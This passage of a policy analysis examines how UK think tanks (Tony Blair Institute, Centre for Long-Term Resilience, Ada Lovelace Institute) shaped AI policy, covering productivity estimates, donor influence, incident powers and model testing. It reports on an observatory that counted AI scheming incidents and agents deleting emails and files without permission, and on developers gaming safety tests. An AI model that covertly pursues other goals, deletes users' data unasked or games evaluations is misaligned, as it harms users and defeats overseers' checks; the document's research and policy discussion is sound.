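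The institute also checked some results against an experiment on consultancy-style work. GPT-4's ratings implied time savings of 24.7% for management analysts and 19.5% for project managers, which the institute considered very close to the experiment's findings. The check is useful but covers only two desk jobs in a workforce that includes prison officers and paramedics. It is also less informative if the researchers had tuned their prompts on similar studies.

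The Tony Blair Institute defended the general approach by comparing a language model to the wisdom of the crowd, since it has learned from so many people's writing. A crowd is accurate when its members make different mistakes, which cancel out. GPT-4 may make the same mistake on all 19,281 questions, and averaging its answers won't remove it. If it overestimates each time saving by a third, the total will also be a third too high.

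The essay *Credible Estimates and Open Science* criticises the institute for using no human ratings and for giving too little detail for anyone to repeat the work. It also doubts that experts could judge tasks out of context, so human raters might not have done much better. For example, one O*NET task is compiling data for environmental reports. People already use software for this, and better AI would change what the task involves, so it is unclear what share of it AI could "do".

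Trials avoid this problem because they measure what people do with AI. The AI Security Institute designed a pilot in which people did work based on O*NET activities, with access to AI assigned at random. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, presented the results of another trial when he appeared with Blair at a London festival in 2025. The UK government had found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved officials an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a normal working day. The Tony Blair Institute's estimate of a fifth would be nearly 90 minutes. The trial does not disprove that estimate, which covers everything from chatbots to robots, because Copilot is only one tool. But it suggests that much of the estimated saving would have to come from tools that officials are not yet using.

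GPT-4's ratings could help a department decide where to run trials, because they show which jobs contain many tasks that look suitable for AI, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much money a chancellor will have available. The institute used them for such an estimate and also to project public debt. It calculated that if the government cut its workforce by a sixth and kept the savings, debt in 2050 would be lower by 27% of GDP.

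### Sovereignty and the "techlash"

By 2026 the institute was also arguing against things that might slow adoption, including the wish for national independence in AI. In January it published *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper on how much control a country needs over the AI it uses. The press release, the Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026), says that few countries could make all their own AI, including the chips and the leading models, and that trying would cost too much and take too long. It recommends that governments instead control a few critical systems, steer others through regulation and purchasing, and depend on foreign suppliers for the rest.

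The expected pace of AI matters here because a country that spends ten years building its own models would use worse ones in the meantime. Blair promised in his foreword that AI would not erode the sovereignty of countries "deploying it widely". The institute still wanted Britain to have a national AI laboratory, but one different from Sentinel. A piece in its *Reimagined State* series proposes an open-source laboratory that would give Britain influence "without trying to own the frontier".

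Public opinion was the other obstacle. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership*, published in July 2026, reports a poll in which 45% of British adults saw AI as a risk to society and 16% as an opportunity. The institute opposed halting the construction of data centres and compared the backlash against AI to the one against nuclear power. It wrote that "frontier AI development will continue regardless of national policy choices". It also warned ministers against overselling AI, which it called "not a silver bullet" for public services with old computers and scattered data. In 2024 it had thought governments could eliminate some backlogs within one parliament.

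Blair repeated the warning in September, with two new papers, one on independent testing of AI products and the other titled *How to Build an AI-Enabled State*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Insights* page introduces the second with the line "The age of AI demands a new model of government". It proposes a stronger centre to drive the use of technology, similar to the Mission Control of 2024. Koopman (2026), in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, quotes Blair calling AI "simply the thing: the defining technological reality of our age". Blair said that countries that failed to absorb earlier technologies had suffered "profound and compounding disadvantage".

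Just before Blair made this case, a former Anthropic researcher had accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives", and Amodei and Altman had backed calls to pace work at the frontier. Blair's argument did not directly contradict them, because it concerned how fast governments should use existing models rather than how fast companies should build stronger ones. But a minister who heard both messages in the same fortnight might have found them hard to reconcile.

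### From a fast pace to adopting now

These arguments don't depend on a date for AGI, so a forecaster who expects it in 2028 and one who expects it in 2045 could both accept them. The institute reasons that AI is already useful, that it will keep improving whatever any one country does, and that late adopters fall further behind each year, so governments should start now.

Rapid improvement can also be a reason to wait. A department that signs a five-year contract for today's AI may still be paying for it when something better costs a tenth as much. The institute can reasonably answer that linking government records and hiring people who understand AI take years and will be useful whichever models come next. That answer works less well for the hundreds or thousands of specialised tools that departments would build or buy under the 2024 plan.

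The claim about compounding disadvantage also fits some activities better than others. A country whose firms come late to a new industry may find that foreign rivals already have the customers, the skilled workers and the profits to reinvest. A passport office that adopts AI two years late has no such rivals and can copy what worked elsewhere. The claim that nobody can stop AI concerns development at the frontier. But the institute itself wrote in July 2024 that how quickly the British state adopts AI was "within the government's gift to determine".

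The institute bases its figures on much slower progress than Blair's language suggests. In its main estimate, AI stays at its 2024 level. In a second version, AI improves enough to save another 1% of workers' time each year, and the yearly net saving reaches 1.9% of GDP by 2050 instead of about 1.3%. AGI would surely change the public sector by more than that. If Hassabis's forecast of AGI by 2029 is right, these figures are far too low, and the accompanying plans for retraining and redundancy are far too small.

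### Ellison's money and Oracle

In September 2025 two investigative newsrooms, Democracy for Sale and Lighthouse Reports, published *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*, by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin. The article drew on public records, freedom-of-information requests and interviews with 29 current and former staff of the institute, most of them anonymous. It found that Ellison's foundation had donated or pledged at least £257 million to the institute since 2021. Policy Exchange would need about sixty years to raise as much at its 2023–24 income of £4.3 million. The Tony Blair Institute had grown to more than 900 staff working in at least 45 countries. The institute replied that Ellison was one of many major funders, and Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, said there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced".

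Ellison's company, Oracle, sells databases and cloud computing to governments and has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022. Former staff said that the two organisations held retreats and regular calls together, and that Oracle employees put meetings in their calendars to "scope out opportunities". Awo Ablo sat on the boards of both. One former senior adviser called the two "inseparable" on technology policy. The institute replied that they were separate and worked together to help some of the world's poorest countries, and that it "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests".

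Staff who had worked in those countries described their jobs as close to "tech sales" and worried that governments would end up dependent on Oracle services that were free only at first. Officials in Kenya had reportedly heard so many pitches that they joked about "Uncle Larry". The institute said that it took no part in its clients' purchasing and that the choice of supplier was "solely a government decision". Two employees also recalled that sections on risk began to disappear from their draft reports, and Geoghegan and colleagues print no specific response from the institute to this claim.

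In Britain, the charge concerns data. In February 2025, Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that superintelligence was coming sooner than expected and that governments should prepare by unifying their data, including the "fragmented" records of the National Health Service. Two weeks later, in a paper on a national data library, the institute described Britain's data infrastructure as "fragmented and unfit for purpose". The wording is similar, but the institute had already asked for linked government data in May 2024, and most people who have worked with British public records would describe them at least as harshly.

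An August 2024 institute paper on health records is harder to explain away. It found "good reasons" to build on a system run by Oracle, but described using a system run by Oracle's competitor Palantir as "a controversial option". Palantir's role in the health service was controversial, so the judgement may have been sincere. But the institute was still comparing suppliers, one of which was its main donor's company. The institute replied that it is impartial and works with technology companies because it believes in technology.

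### Staff in the technology department

The institute also placed people inside government. Tom Westgarth, one of its staff, joined the small team working on Matt Clifford's AI action plan while the institute paid his salary. When Blair and Hague welcomed that plan in 2025 for adopting measures they had long advocated, they were partly praising the work of an institute employee. Kirsty Innes, whom Blair and Hague list as a contributor to their 2023 paper, became a special adviser in the technology department after working at Labour Together, another think tank.

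openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* describes a stranger case. The institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded that person straight back to the same job. British rules restrict former officials from lobbying their old colleagues, and openDemocracy suggested that the arrangement might be a loophole. Faculty and the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research company that Ellison funds in Oxford, also had staff in the department.

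The institute publicly recommended such exchanges in 2024, proposing "two-way secondment schemes" with AI companies because government pay was too low to attract specialists. The official who returned to the same desk presumably held much the same views before the institute hired them, so the move shows the institute's access to government more clearly than its power to persuade officials. The public can still reasonably ask who is paying the people who write AI policy.

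Documents also show direct persuasion. Blair told Kyle in a private meeting that there was "no other route to growth" than AI, and encouraged him to meet the Ellison Institute. In May 2025 Kyle told his officials to work with the Tony Blair Institute on the national data library and attached its "initial scoping work". Labour had promised the library in its manifesto, so the institute did not put it on the agenda, but the minister's email is close to the best evidence one could expect of influence on the details. Asked about these contacts, the government said that it dealt with a "wide range of stakeholders" and published lists of ministers' meetings.

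The institute's proposals on health data followed a similar path. In May 2024 it proposed a single "front door" to health-service data, hosted outside the health service. Its health director, Charlotte Refsum, then joined a government working group on data, and the government's ten-year health plan adopted both ideas. But the host was to be Wellcome, a medical charity, which is evidence against the suspicion that the proposal was meant to enrich Oracle.

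### What the money changed

There is little sign that Ellison changed the institute's view of how fast AI is advancing. His foundation was already funding the institute when Blair and Hague warned ministers against predicting dates, and the institute did not base its later papers on his claim about superintelligence. The donations alone also cannot explain the institute's turn from safety to adoption, since they began before it took up either. By 2024 Britain had a safety institute, chatbots were in wide use, and an incoming government badly wanted growth without higher taxes. Those conditions might have led any think tank close to Labour to write about productivity.

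The evidence about its advice is more troubling. The institute's accounts show that it gave technology-related support in one in five of the countries where it worked in 2020, and in more than four in five by 2022. The donations arrived between those years, but most of the pandemic also fell then, and governments needed systems to track vaccines. The staff testimony suggests that the donations caused the shift. People who left unhappy are more likely to talk to reporters, although 29 is a large number to dismiss. On the other side, the institute's sovereignty paper advises governments to diversify their suppliers and avoid lock-in, and the 2024 plan leaves most choices of cloud provider to departments. Earlier drafts of the health-records paper, or of the reports that lost their sections on risk, would be better evidence than further interviews.

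The money clearly extended the institute's reach. It paid for hundreds of staff, and an organisation with that much income can lend a government department an employee for free, which few of its competitors can afford.

Even so, ministers do not always follow Blair's lead. In the month Blair warned about the techlash, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to seek a global code on AI's benefits and risks. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, reports growing pressure on Burnham's government to legislate for frontier AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took a position the institute probably welcomed, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

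## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience on preparing for AI emergencies

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT appeared, the British government said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Non-aligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The strategy gave no date for AGI and no estimate of how likely it was.

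The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, has since taken much the same position. It asks ministers to prepare for serious harm from AI without first deciding when they expect AGI, as they might prepare for a pandemic that could start at any time.

### The AGI sentence in the 2021 strategy

Officials put the effects of existing AI systems first and granted that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but noted that worry about AI safety went well beyond the fringes of the field. The accompanying promises were modest. The Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit, would coordinate departments' assessments of long-term risks, and ministers might use their powers over company takeovers against a few worrying actors.

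The centre had published its own advice three months earlier. *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021) urged the government to prepare better for extreme risks, including AI. Angus Mercer ran the centre. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, according to the report.

The centre published first and had a co-author with access to officials, but that is thin evidence that it prompted the sentence. Ord worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers had been writing about non-aligned AGI for years, and officials could have heard the same concern from Cambridge or from AI scientists. The credit probably belongs to this small community as a whole.

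### A joint reply with OpenAI

In 2022 the government asked an independent panel to review how much computing power Britain would need. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group, says it responded to this Future of Compute Review jointly with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI and OpenAI. The panel reported in March 2023.

The three research groups had good reason to work with OpenAI, since few outsiders in 2022 knew what it took to train a frontier model. They also did so openly, unlike in a private briefing, by putting all four names on the reply. But OpenAI had a stake in the answer, because it buys huge amounts of compute and would be an obvious target for any rules on it. A joint reply contains only what every signatory will accept, so readers cannot tell whether the other three left anything out to get OpenAI to sign.

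The centre's later work suggests that the partnership did not make it timid. By 2025 it wanted ministers to be able to force companies like OpenAI to hand over information and withdraw models. It also had less to lose from a falling-out than a think tank that relies on executives' forecasts, because its proposals don't depend on Altman being right about when AGI will arrive.

### Risk across the life of an AI system

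The centre set out its general approach in August 2023 in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a briefing written with the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) divided the life of an AI system into three stages and asked what could go wrong at each.

In the first stage, developers design, train and test a model. They may use people's private data, leave security holes, consume a lot of energy, or produce a model that has dangerous abilities and does not reliably do what they intended. The briefing cites InstructGPT as one example. OpenAI had tuned it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on committing a robbery when a user asked. Researchers suspected that it had seen too few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the consequences.

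The second stage is the model's release and immediate use, when accidents and deliberate misuse become possible. Problems from the first stage can grow here. For example, criminals can exploit a model's ability to deceive if developers haven't dealt with it. The third stage is the slower spread of AI through society, which can affect jobs and public trust even when no single system has failed.

| Goal | Main measures in the 2023 briefing |
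|---|---|
| Visibility and understanding | Developers report on their models to regulators; officials collect and analyse incidents; government tracks job losses and the pace of AI progress |
| Best practice | Training methods that protect privacy; impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards; watermarks on AI-generated content |
| Incentives and enforcement | Investment in independent assurance; "red lines" against autonomous agents in critical infrastructure; a study of licensing, registration and liability |

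The main argument, about the first stage, is that if general-purpose models kept improving quickly, ministers would also need rules for how developers build and first release certain models. Governments usually regulate a technology where people use it, through the regulators for medicine, transport and so on. Janjeva and colleagues reasoned that with such rapid progress, people might not be able to foresee every risk in every sector. The argument depends on the pace of progress, but it would hold whether AGI was five years away or thirty.

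They were rather sceptical of the habit of forecasting. AI developers, they wrote, had been naming the same dangers since at least 1972, including loss of control and cut-throat international competition, but had preferred predicting risks to proposing policies that might have helped at the time. They also worried that disagreement among experts let the loudest voices, "often found in industry", set the agenda.

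The briefing gives GPT-4's size as 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and cites a post on the blogging site Medium. OpenAI had not published the figure. The briefing's demand for reporting to regulators looks reasonable when researchers at a national institute have to rely on a blog for a basic fact about the world's best-known model.

Other measures were less developed, such as the proposal to "explore" licensing and liability, which would not commit anyone to act. The red lines were firmer, since they would keep humans in control of the power supply and the nuclear deterrent however capable AI agents became.

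### The 2025 report on AI security incidents

The centre then concentrated on what happens after something goes wrong. In 2024 it called for a national system for reporting AI incidents. UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* describes the centre's concern that the technology department might not hear about failures in public services, misuse of models, or harm from AI companions and therapists.

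In a related essay, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, centre staff members Jess Whittlestone and Tommy Shaffer Shane wrote that AI models "could be widely proliferated within a few years". This is the closest the centre has come to a timeline claim, but it concerns how far models might spread, which is easier to judge than when one will match human beings.

Shaffer Shane, the centre's director of AI policy, wrote the fuller plan, *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published on 30 September 2025 during Labour's annual conference. It contains 34 proposals for the government's promised AI bill. He had in mind emergencies such as disruption of critical infrastructure and an AI-assisted terrorist attack.

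He started from a concession. Britain was unlikely to control how American companies built their models, so it should expect "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want", he told TIME, and get ready for the consequences. The plan borrows its structure from Britain's strategy for biological threats. Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, lists four objectives:

- **Anticipation:** government gets information about threats from frontier AI early enough to assess them.
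- **Prevention:** officials and companies manage the threats they already know about.
- **Preparation:** government and leading AI companies regularly rehearse their response.
- **Response:** ministers can order companies to act quickly during a crisis.

The last objective needs new laws. Shaffer Shane wanted ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do, and restrict access to a model in an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. He argued that ministers would currently turn to laws that are 20 or 50 years old and find that the levers were "not really attached to anything".

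This argument is better than the claim that the government lacks the powers it needs. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, if a serious emergency is happening or imminent and existing law is not enough. In principle, ministers could use the Act to restrict an AI model. But no government has ever made emergency regulations under it, even during the pandemic, and lawyers would have to draft the rules while the emergency was under way.

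### How an attack might unfold

Suppose attackers use AI agents to break into the control systems of several English water companies. The agents run on an American company's model, hosted in the United States. Two days earlier, the AI company's staff had noticed some suspicious accounts and closed them.

| Moment | Under existing law | Under the centre's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday: the AI company finds the accounts | It may tell British officials, but does not have to | It must report them if they count as a serious incident |
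| Monday morning: pumps fail | Water companies must notify their regulator within 72 hours; the AI company has no such duty | Officials and the AI company have rehearsed this and know whom to call |
| Monday night: officials need to know how the attackers got past the model's safeguards | They ask, and the company decides what to share | Ministers order the company to tell them |
| Tuesday: new accounts continue the attack | Ministers ask the company to suspend its agents, or start drafting emergency regulations | Ministers order the company to restrict access |

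A sensible company would probably cooperate on Monday night with or without a legal order, because it would not want to be blamed for dry taps. An order matters more if the company denies its model was involved, or if suspending its agents would cut off thousands of paying customers to stop a handful of attackers. Its lawyers might also tell its engineers to share nothing until they have worked out who is liable. In those cases ministers could lose a day or two.

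The report on Saturday might be more useful than all the later powers, since it could have warned the water companies before the attack. However, AI companies routinely close a few suspicious accounts. Officials would receive more reports than they could handle if the law treated every such case as a serious incident, but the warning would come too late if the law required proven damage. Much therefore depends on how Parliament defines a serious incident.

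The power to restrict access has a larger gap. A British minister can put pressure on an American company through its British offices and customers, but cutting off British users would not stop attackers who connect from abroad. Only a worldwide restriction would stop them, and the American government might object to a British minister ordering one. If the attackers were running a downloaded open model on their own machines, no company could withdraw it.

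That last case is a difficulty for the centre, because its own staff expected models to spread widely within a few years. The more widely models spread, the less a power to restrict access will achieve, and the more Britain will depend on the more routine parts of the plan, such as rehearsals and making sure water companies can run their pumps by hand. The power also depends on the AI company still being able to control its own system, so it would help against misuse, but much less against an AI that nobody could switch off.

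### Cost, misuse and investment

Preparing for emergencies costs money every year, including the years when nothing happens, but the spending can be justified without predicting when AGI will arrive. During a Commons debate in June 2026, an MP put the cost of the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. If the chance of a £2 billion attack were at least one in ten each year, reporting and exercises that cost £20 million a year and reduced the damage by a tenth, or £200 million, would pay for themselves. The £20 million and the one-tenth are invented, and a real assessment would have to justify both figures.

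Misuse of the powers is a more serious worry. A minister who can restrict a model in an emergency might be tempted to do so during a strike or an election, when a chatbot is spreading embarrassing claims. Parliament can limit this by defining the emergency tightly and letting courts review the decision. In the same June sitting, MPs debated a proposal for shutting down data centres, which shows what such limits could look like. Ministers would have had to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and where they stepped in to enforce the rules themselves, operators could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

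Secrecy could weaken those limits. The same bill lets ministers use national-security grounds to give orders to the organisations it regulates, if the orders are necessary and proportionate. An MP asked whether some part of Parliament could examine even the redacted orders, and the minister said yes. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that the MP later complained that a letter from the minister said "something slightly different". The letter said orders would go before Parliament by default, but where security prevented that, the government "could" use other forms of scrutiny. Any emergency power over AI companies would raise the same problem, since much of the evidence would be secret.

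On investment, the centre argues that Britain can regulate the response to disasters rather than the models themselves, which should antagonise Washington and Silicon Valley less than the EU's AI Act. This description only partly fits its own plan, which also wants companies to manage known risks and report incidents in normal times. Those duties would be light for a company that already has a safety team. A power to restrict access could matter more to a British business that has built its product on one model and might lose it overnight. Still, a government with no plan could panic and respond much more crudely, which investors would presumably like even less.

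### Watching for loss of control

In 2026 the centre moved from human misuse of AI towards AI that escapes human control. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, which reproduces the centre's list of publications, shows two reports on the subject in two days that February. One set out how the government could manage the risk, and the other introduced a "Loss of Control Observatory", a prototype for detecting real-world incidents.

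People often post their conversations with chatbots and coding agents on the social network X, especially when something strange has happened. The observatory's researchers analysed more than 183,000 of these transcripts and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that looked like scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues something other than what its user wants. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold over the period. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) reports that agents deleted emails and files without permission, and that the AI Security Institute funded the study.

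The rise is hard to interpret. More people were using agents by March than in October, and a few famous cases may have encouraged others to post their own. Screenshots on X are also a poor sample of how people use AI, and some may be jokes or fakes. But the method finds incidents that laboratory tests would miss, and it costs little. A regular count of incidents is also a useful substitute for a forecast for a think tank that avoids predicting dates, because officials can act on a rising trend without agreeing where it ends.

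Funding from the institute is better evidence of the centre's standing with officials than anything about the 2021 strategy. It also means the centre now takes money from part of the government it is trying to persuade.

### What ministers accepted

Ministers at first conceded little. An MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies the country plans for, would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that officials kept all risks under review. For the centre's purposes, "chronic risk" is the wrong category because it suggests a slow problem rather than a sudden emergency.

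The following week Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, sounded closer to the centre's view. In a written answer, also headed *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), he said that the government was preparing for emerging risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress". His answer, like the 2021 strategy, gave no date.

Public debate then focused on a cruder idea, the "kill switch". Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records the Labour MP Alex Sobel saying that Britain had "no big red button to shut down a data centre". His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have created a way to do this. He drafted it with the campaign group ControlAI, not with the centre, and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the collaboration.

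Sobel said that his amendment would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, but its text was narrower. Ministers could act only after an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and only if that system was already available to many people in Britain or to essential services. They could not have acted against a company secretly training a dangerous model. The text mentioned superintelligence only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months.

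In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords, and the government refused. Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* that the Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relays the reasoning from the BBC that blocking a model in Britain does little if it is still available elsewhere. The title of a report by Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, puts this objection more bluntly.

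The objection is right about an attacker overseas but weaker about systems in Britain. If AI agents inside British power companies began to malfunction, cutting them off in Britain would be the right response. The centre proposed a government power aimed at AI companies, which could be used to cut off the agents without shutting down a data centre that also serves hospitals and banks.

A month later the government took up much of the rest of the agenda. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks. On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment to the cyber bill that would help them find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes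 that detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. This is close to the power to compel information that Shaffer Shane had asked for a year earlier, and the specialist team fits his call for preparation. Neither idea is unusual enough to show that ministers took it from him. Narayan's explanation was that AI agents could increasingly act on their own, which officials could easily have noticed themselves in 2026.

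## The Ada Lovelace Institute's demand for evidence

Like the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Ada Lovelace Institute avoids predicting when AGI will arrive. It starts with documented harms and asks what evidence supports the more ambitious claims about AI. In 2026 it asked this about the government's hope of gaining up to £45 billion a year from digital technology and AI.

### AGI and "frontier AI"

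The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* (July 2023), an explainer, described AGI as AI capable of any task a human could undertake, and more. This is a stricter test than matching people at most economically useful work. The explainer called the term contested, partly because AGI did not exist yet and partly because companies and researchers defined it inconsistently. The definition it quoted from the standards body ISO/IEC was itself inconsistent, requiring "satisfactory" performance on a broad range of tasks in one sentence and ability at every human task in another. The explainer gave no arrival date for AGI and covered it only because the term had entered policy conversations. Since Greg Brockman's announcement in 2026, people have also disagreed about whether AGI already exists.

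The institute was just as wary of the term "frontier AI". *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023), published two months before the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, said there was no agreed way to tell whether a model was at the frontier. Some people in industry claimed that no released model was. The frontier also moves, so a rule written for frontier models would stop covering a model once better ones appeared, even though it was no safer. Policymakers sometimes use training compute as a stand-in because they can measure it, but the institute warned that it might become less reliable as developers learned to build capable models with less compute.

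The institute does discuss speed, mostly how fast existing models spread. In 2023 ministers expected to take at least a year to introduce the first version of their AI rules. The institute thought this reasonable for most technologies but too slow for foundation models, its term for general-purpose models such as GPT-4, because companies were already building them into search engines and office software. An official can check this claim by counting products, without any theory of when AGI will arrive.

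The Ada Lovelace Institute's tone had not changed by the 2024 election. Its *AI in the public sector* welcomed Labour's "tempered ambition" for AI and preferred it to "more speculative claims" about a revolution.

### Existing harms first

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) came out five weeks after Blair and Hague's plan for a national laboratory. It made 18 recommendations, most of them about AI already in use. The government proposed to give existing regulators five principles to apply, but the institute objected that much of the economy, including recruitment and the benefits system, had no regulator with clear responsibility for AI.

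Suppose a screening program wrongly rejects someone for a job. The applicant may not know that the employer used software, and has no obvious regulator to complain to. If a large developer's model is at fault, the developer's contract may leave the employer to pay for the harm. The institute wanted ministers to review the applicant's legal rights, pilot an AI ombudsman to take up such complaints, and clarify the law so that liability falls on whoever can best prevent the harm. The longer *Regulating AI in the UK* report cites a survey in which 62% of the British public said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 59% wanted a clear way to appeal to a human.

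Davies and Birtwistle feared that the summit would leave such cases out. They sorted AI harms into accidents, misuse, harms from the way companies build AI (such as poor working conditions), and changes to society as a whole. They argued that a definition of safety based mainly on extreme risks would put every existing system outside international rules. They added that danger depends on where people use a system as well as on how capable it is, so an old model can do serious damage in a new setting.

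The Ada Lovelace Institute also disagreed with Blair and Hague about who should judge the risks. Blair and Hague had wanted ministers to hear more from leading technology companies. The institute thought the government already relied largely on industry to understand where AI was going, and asked for analysts inside government instead. After the summit, the institute signed a civil-society statement warning that treating "a narrow section of the AI industry" as the main experts would concentrate power further. The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League also signed the statement.

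The institute argued that addressing existing harms and "putative 'existential' risks" would probably require the same government capabilities. One of its proposals was that developers notify the government when they begin a large training run, to give officials early warning of new abilities. Blair and Hague had asked for nearly the same thing.

The argument about shared capabilities applies well to notification, incident records and powers to demand information. It applies less well to specialised work, because an ombudsman who handles a rejected job applicant's complaint needs different expertise from a scientist who tests whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Ministers with a limited budget still have to choose which of the two to fund.

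The description of extreme risks as speculative has held up less well. Davies and Birtwistle called some of the harms "difficult or impossible to prove". By September 2026 OpenAI had delayed a model because its hacking ability might be critical. Testers can measure that danger, and it appears first in the most capable models. The institute had included misuse in its list of harms, so its definition of safety could cover this case, but its objection to focusing on the frontier looks weaker than it did.

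### What a model test can establish

The government's new AI Safety Institute (AISI) had been testing models for about six months when the Ada Lovelace Institute assessed its work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) accepted that tests can reveal what a model can do, but denied that they can show whether products built on the model are safe.

Developers can game the tests, for example by training a model on the questions. A company could also let officials test one version of a model, then adjust it and release a product that behaves differently, which the institute compared to a "bait-and-switch". The most basic difficulty is that safety depends on how a model is used. A test of GPT-4 cannot show whether a nurse will put too much trust in a medical app built on it, because that depends on the nurse, the app and how busy the ward is.

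The institute compared AISI's testing with drug regulation, where officials know roughly who will take a medicine and can refuse to approve it. AISI had no power to block a model, and according to press reports the institute cited, three of the four main developers had failed to give it early access to their latest models. Where it had access, it usually sent questions to the model without seeing the training data. The institute wanted laws to compel access and to let AISI and other regulators block unsafe models or products. It also wanted AISI to work with sector regulators to test real products. It expected an effective system to cost more than £100 million a year, perhaps paid for by a levy on industry.

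Two months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute published its fuller research, *Under the radar?* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and a literature review. The institute ranked three uses of model tests from most to least workable at the time: exploring risks to inform policy, investigating a particular model or company, and deciding whether a model may go on sale.

Demanding a power to block models may be consistent with ranking tests for that purpose last, though the combination seems odd. If tests can find dangers but can't rule them out, as AISI's chief scientist has said, a regulator could block a model that fails without certifying one that passes.

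All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that AISI does not try to declare any system safe. When the UK government launched AISI, it gave the institute the task of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances, and tests are better suited to that task than to licensing. The criticism therefore applies more to ministers who rely on tests instead of laws than to the people who run the tests.

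The Ada Lovelace Institute's own argument also weakens the drug comparison. A drug regulator judges a medicine for a particular illness, but hundreds of products may use the same foundation model. Approving each product would take many more officials, while approving only the model would leave out the context that the institute considers essential. Its plan to involve sector regulators is a reasonable compromise, though they would have to set priorities.

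Access has improved since 2024, and the AI Security Institute now lists early access to leading models among its advantages, but the complaint about legal powers still applies.

### The productivity briefing of May 2026

The institute then turned from claims about danger to claims about savings. The 2025 Spending Review promised "a step change in investment in digital and AI across public services". The savings estimates behind it reached £45 billion a year, nearly a fifth of what the public sector spent on wages in 2022–23 and a little more than the Tony Blair Institute's figure of about £40 billion.

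Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies examined how governments, companies and outside researchers produce these productivity estimates in *Measuring up: Evaluating claims about AI and productivity in the UK public sector*. They did not aim to single out particular studies, and they gave no total of their own. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, quotes their warning that one estimate can "lock in technology choices for years to come".

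Imogen Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, sets out the findings in an article also called *Measuring up*. Most studies measure time or money saved but don't check whether the service improved. They rarely count the cost of a system over its whole life, or what else the government could have done with the money. Few follow a pilot after it ends. Results vary widely, but favourable figures get the headlines.

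Some methods have built-in errors. Many surveys ask people how much time AI saved them, but people are bad at judging how they spend their time, and some surveys don't let them answer that a task took longer. Other studies, including the Tony Blair Institute's, use a language model to judge which tasks a language model could do. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings* reports the objection that this is circular. The error could go either way, since a 2024 model's estimates may be too high for itself and still too low for the models of 2026. Deshmukh and Davies also found that officials were acquiring tools to produce such estimates automatically, which would spread any flaw in the method across departments.

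The government's best-known trial has some of these problems. The Government Digital Service's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* (2025) covers 20,000 officials who used Microsoft's assistant for three months at the end of 2024. The researchers collected usage data and ran a survey and five focus groups. Usage data show how often people opened Copilot, but not how long their work would have taken without it, so the reported saving of 26 minutes a day depends on users' own estimates.

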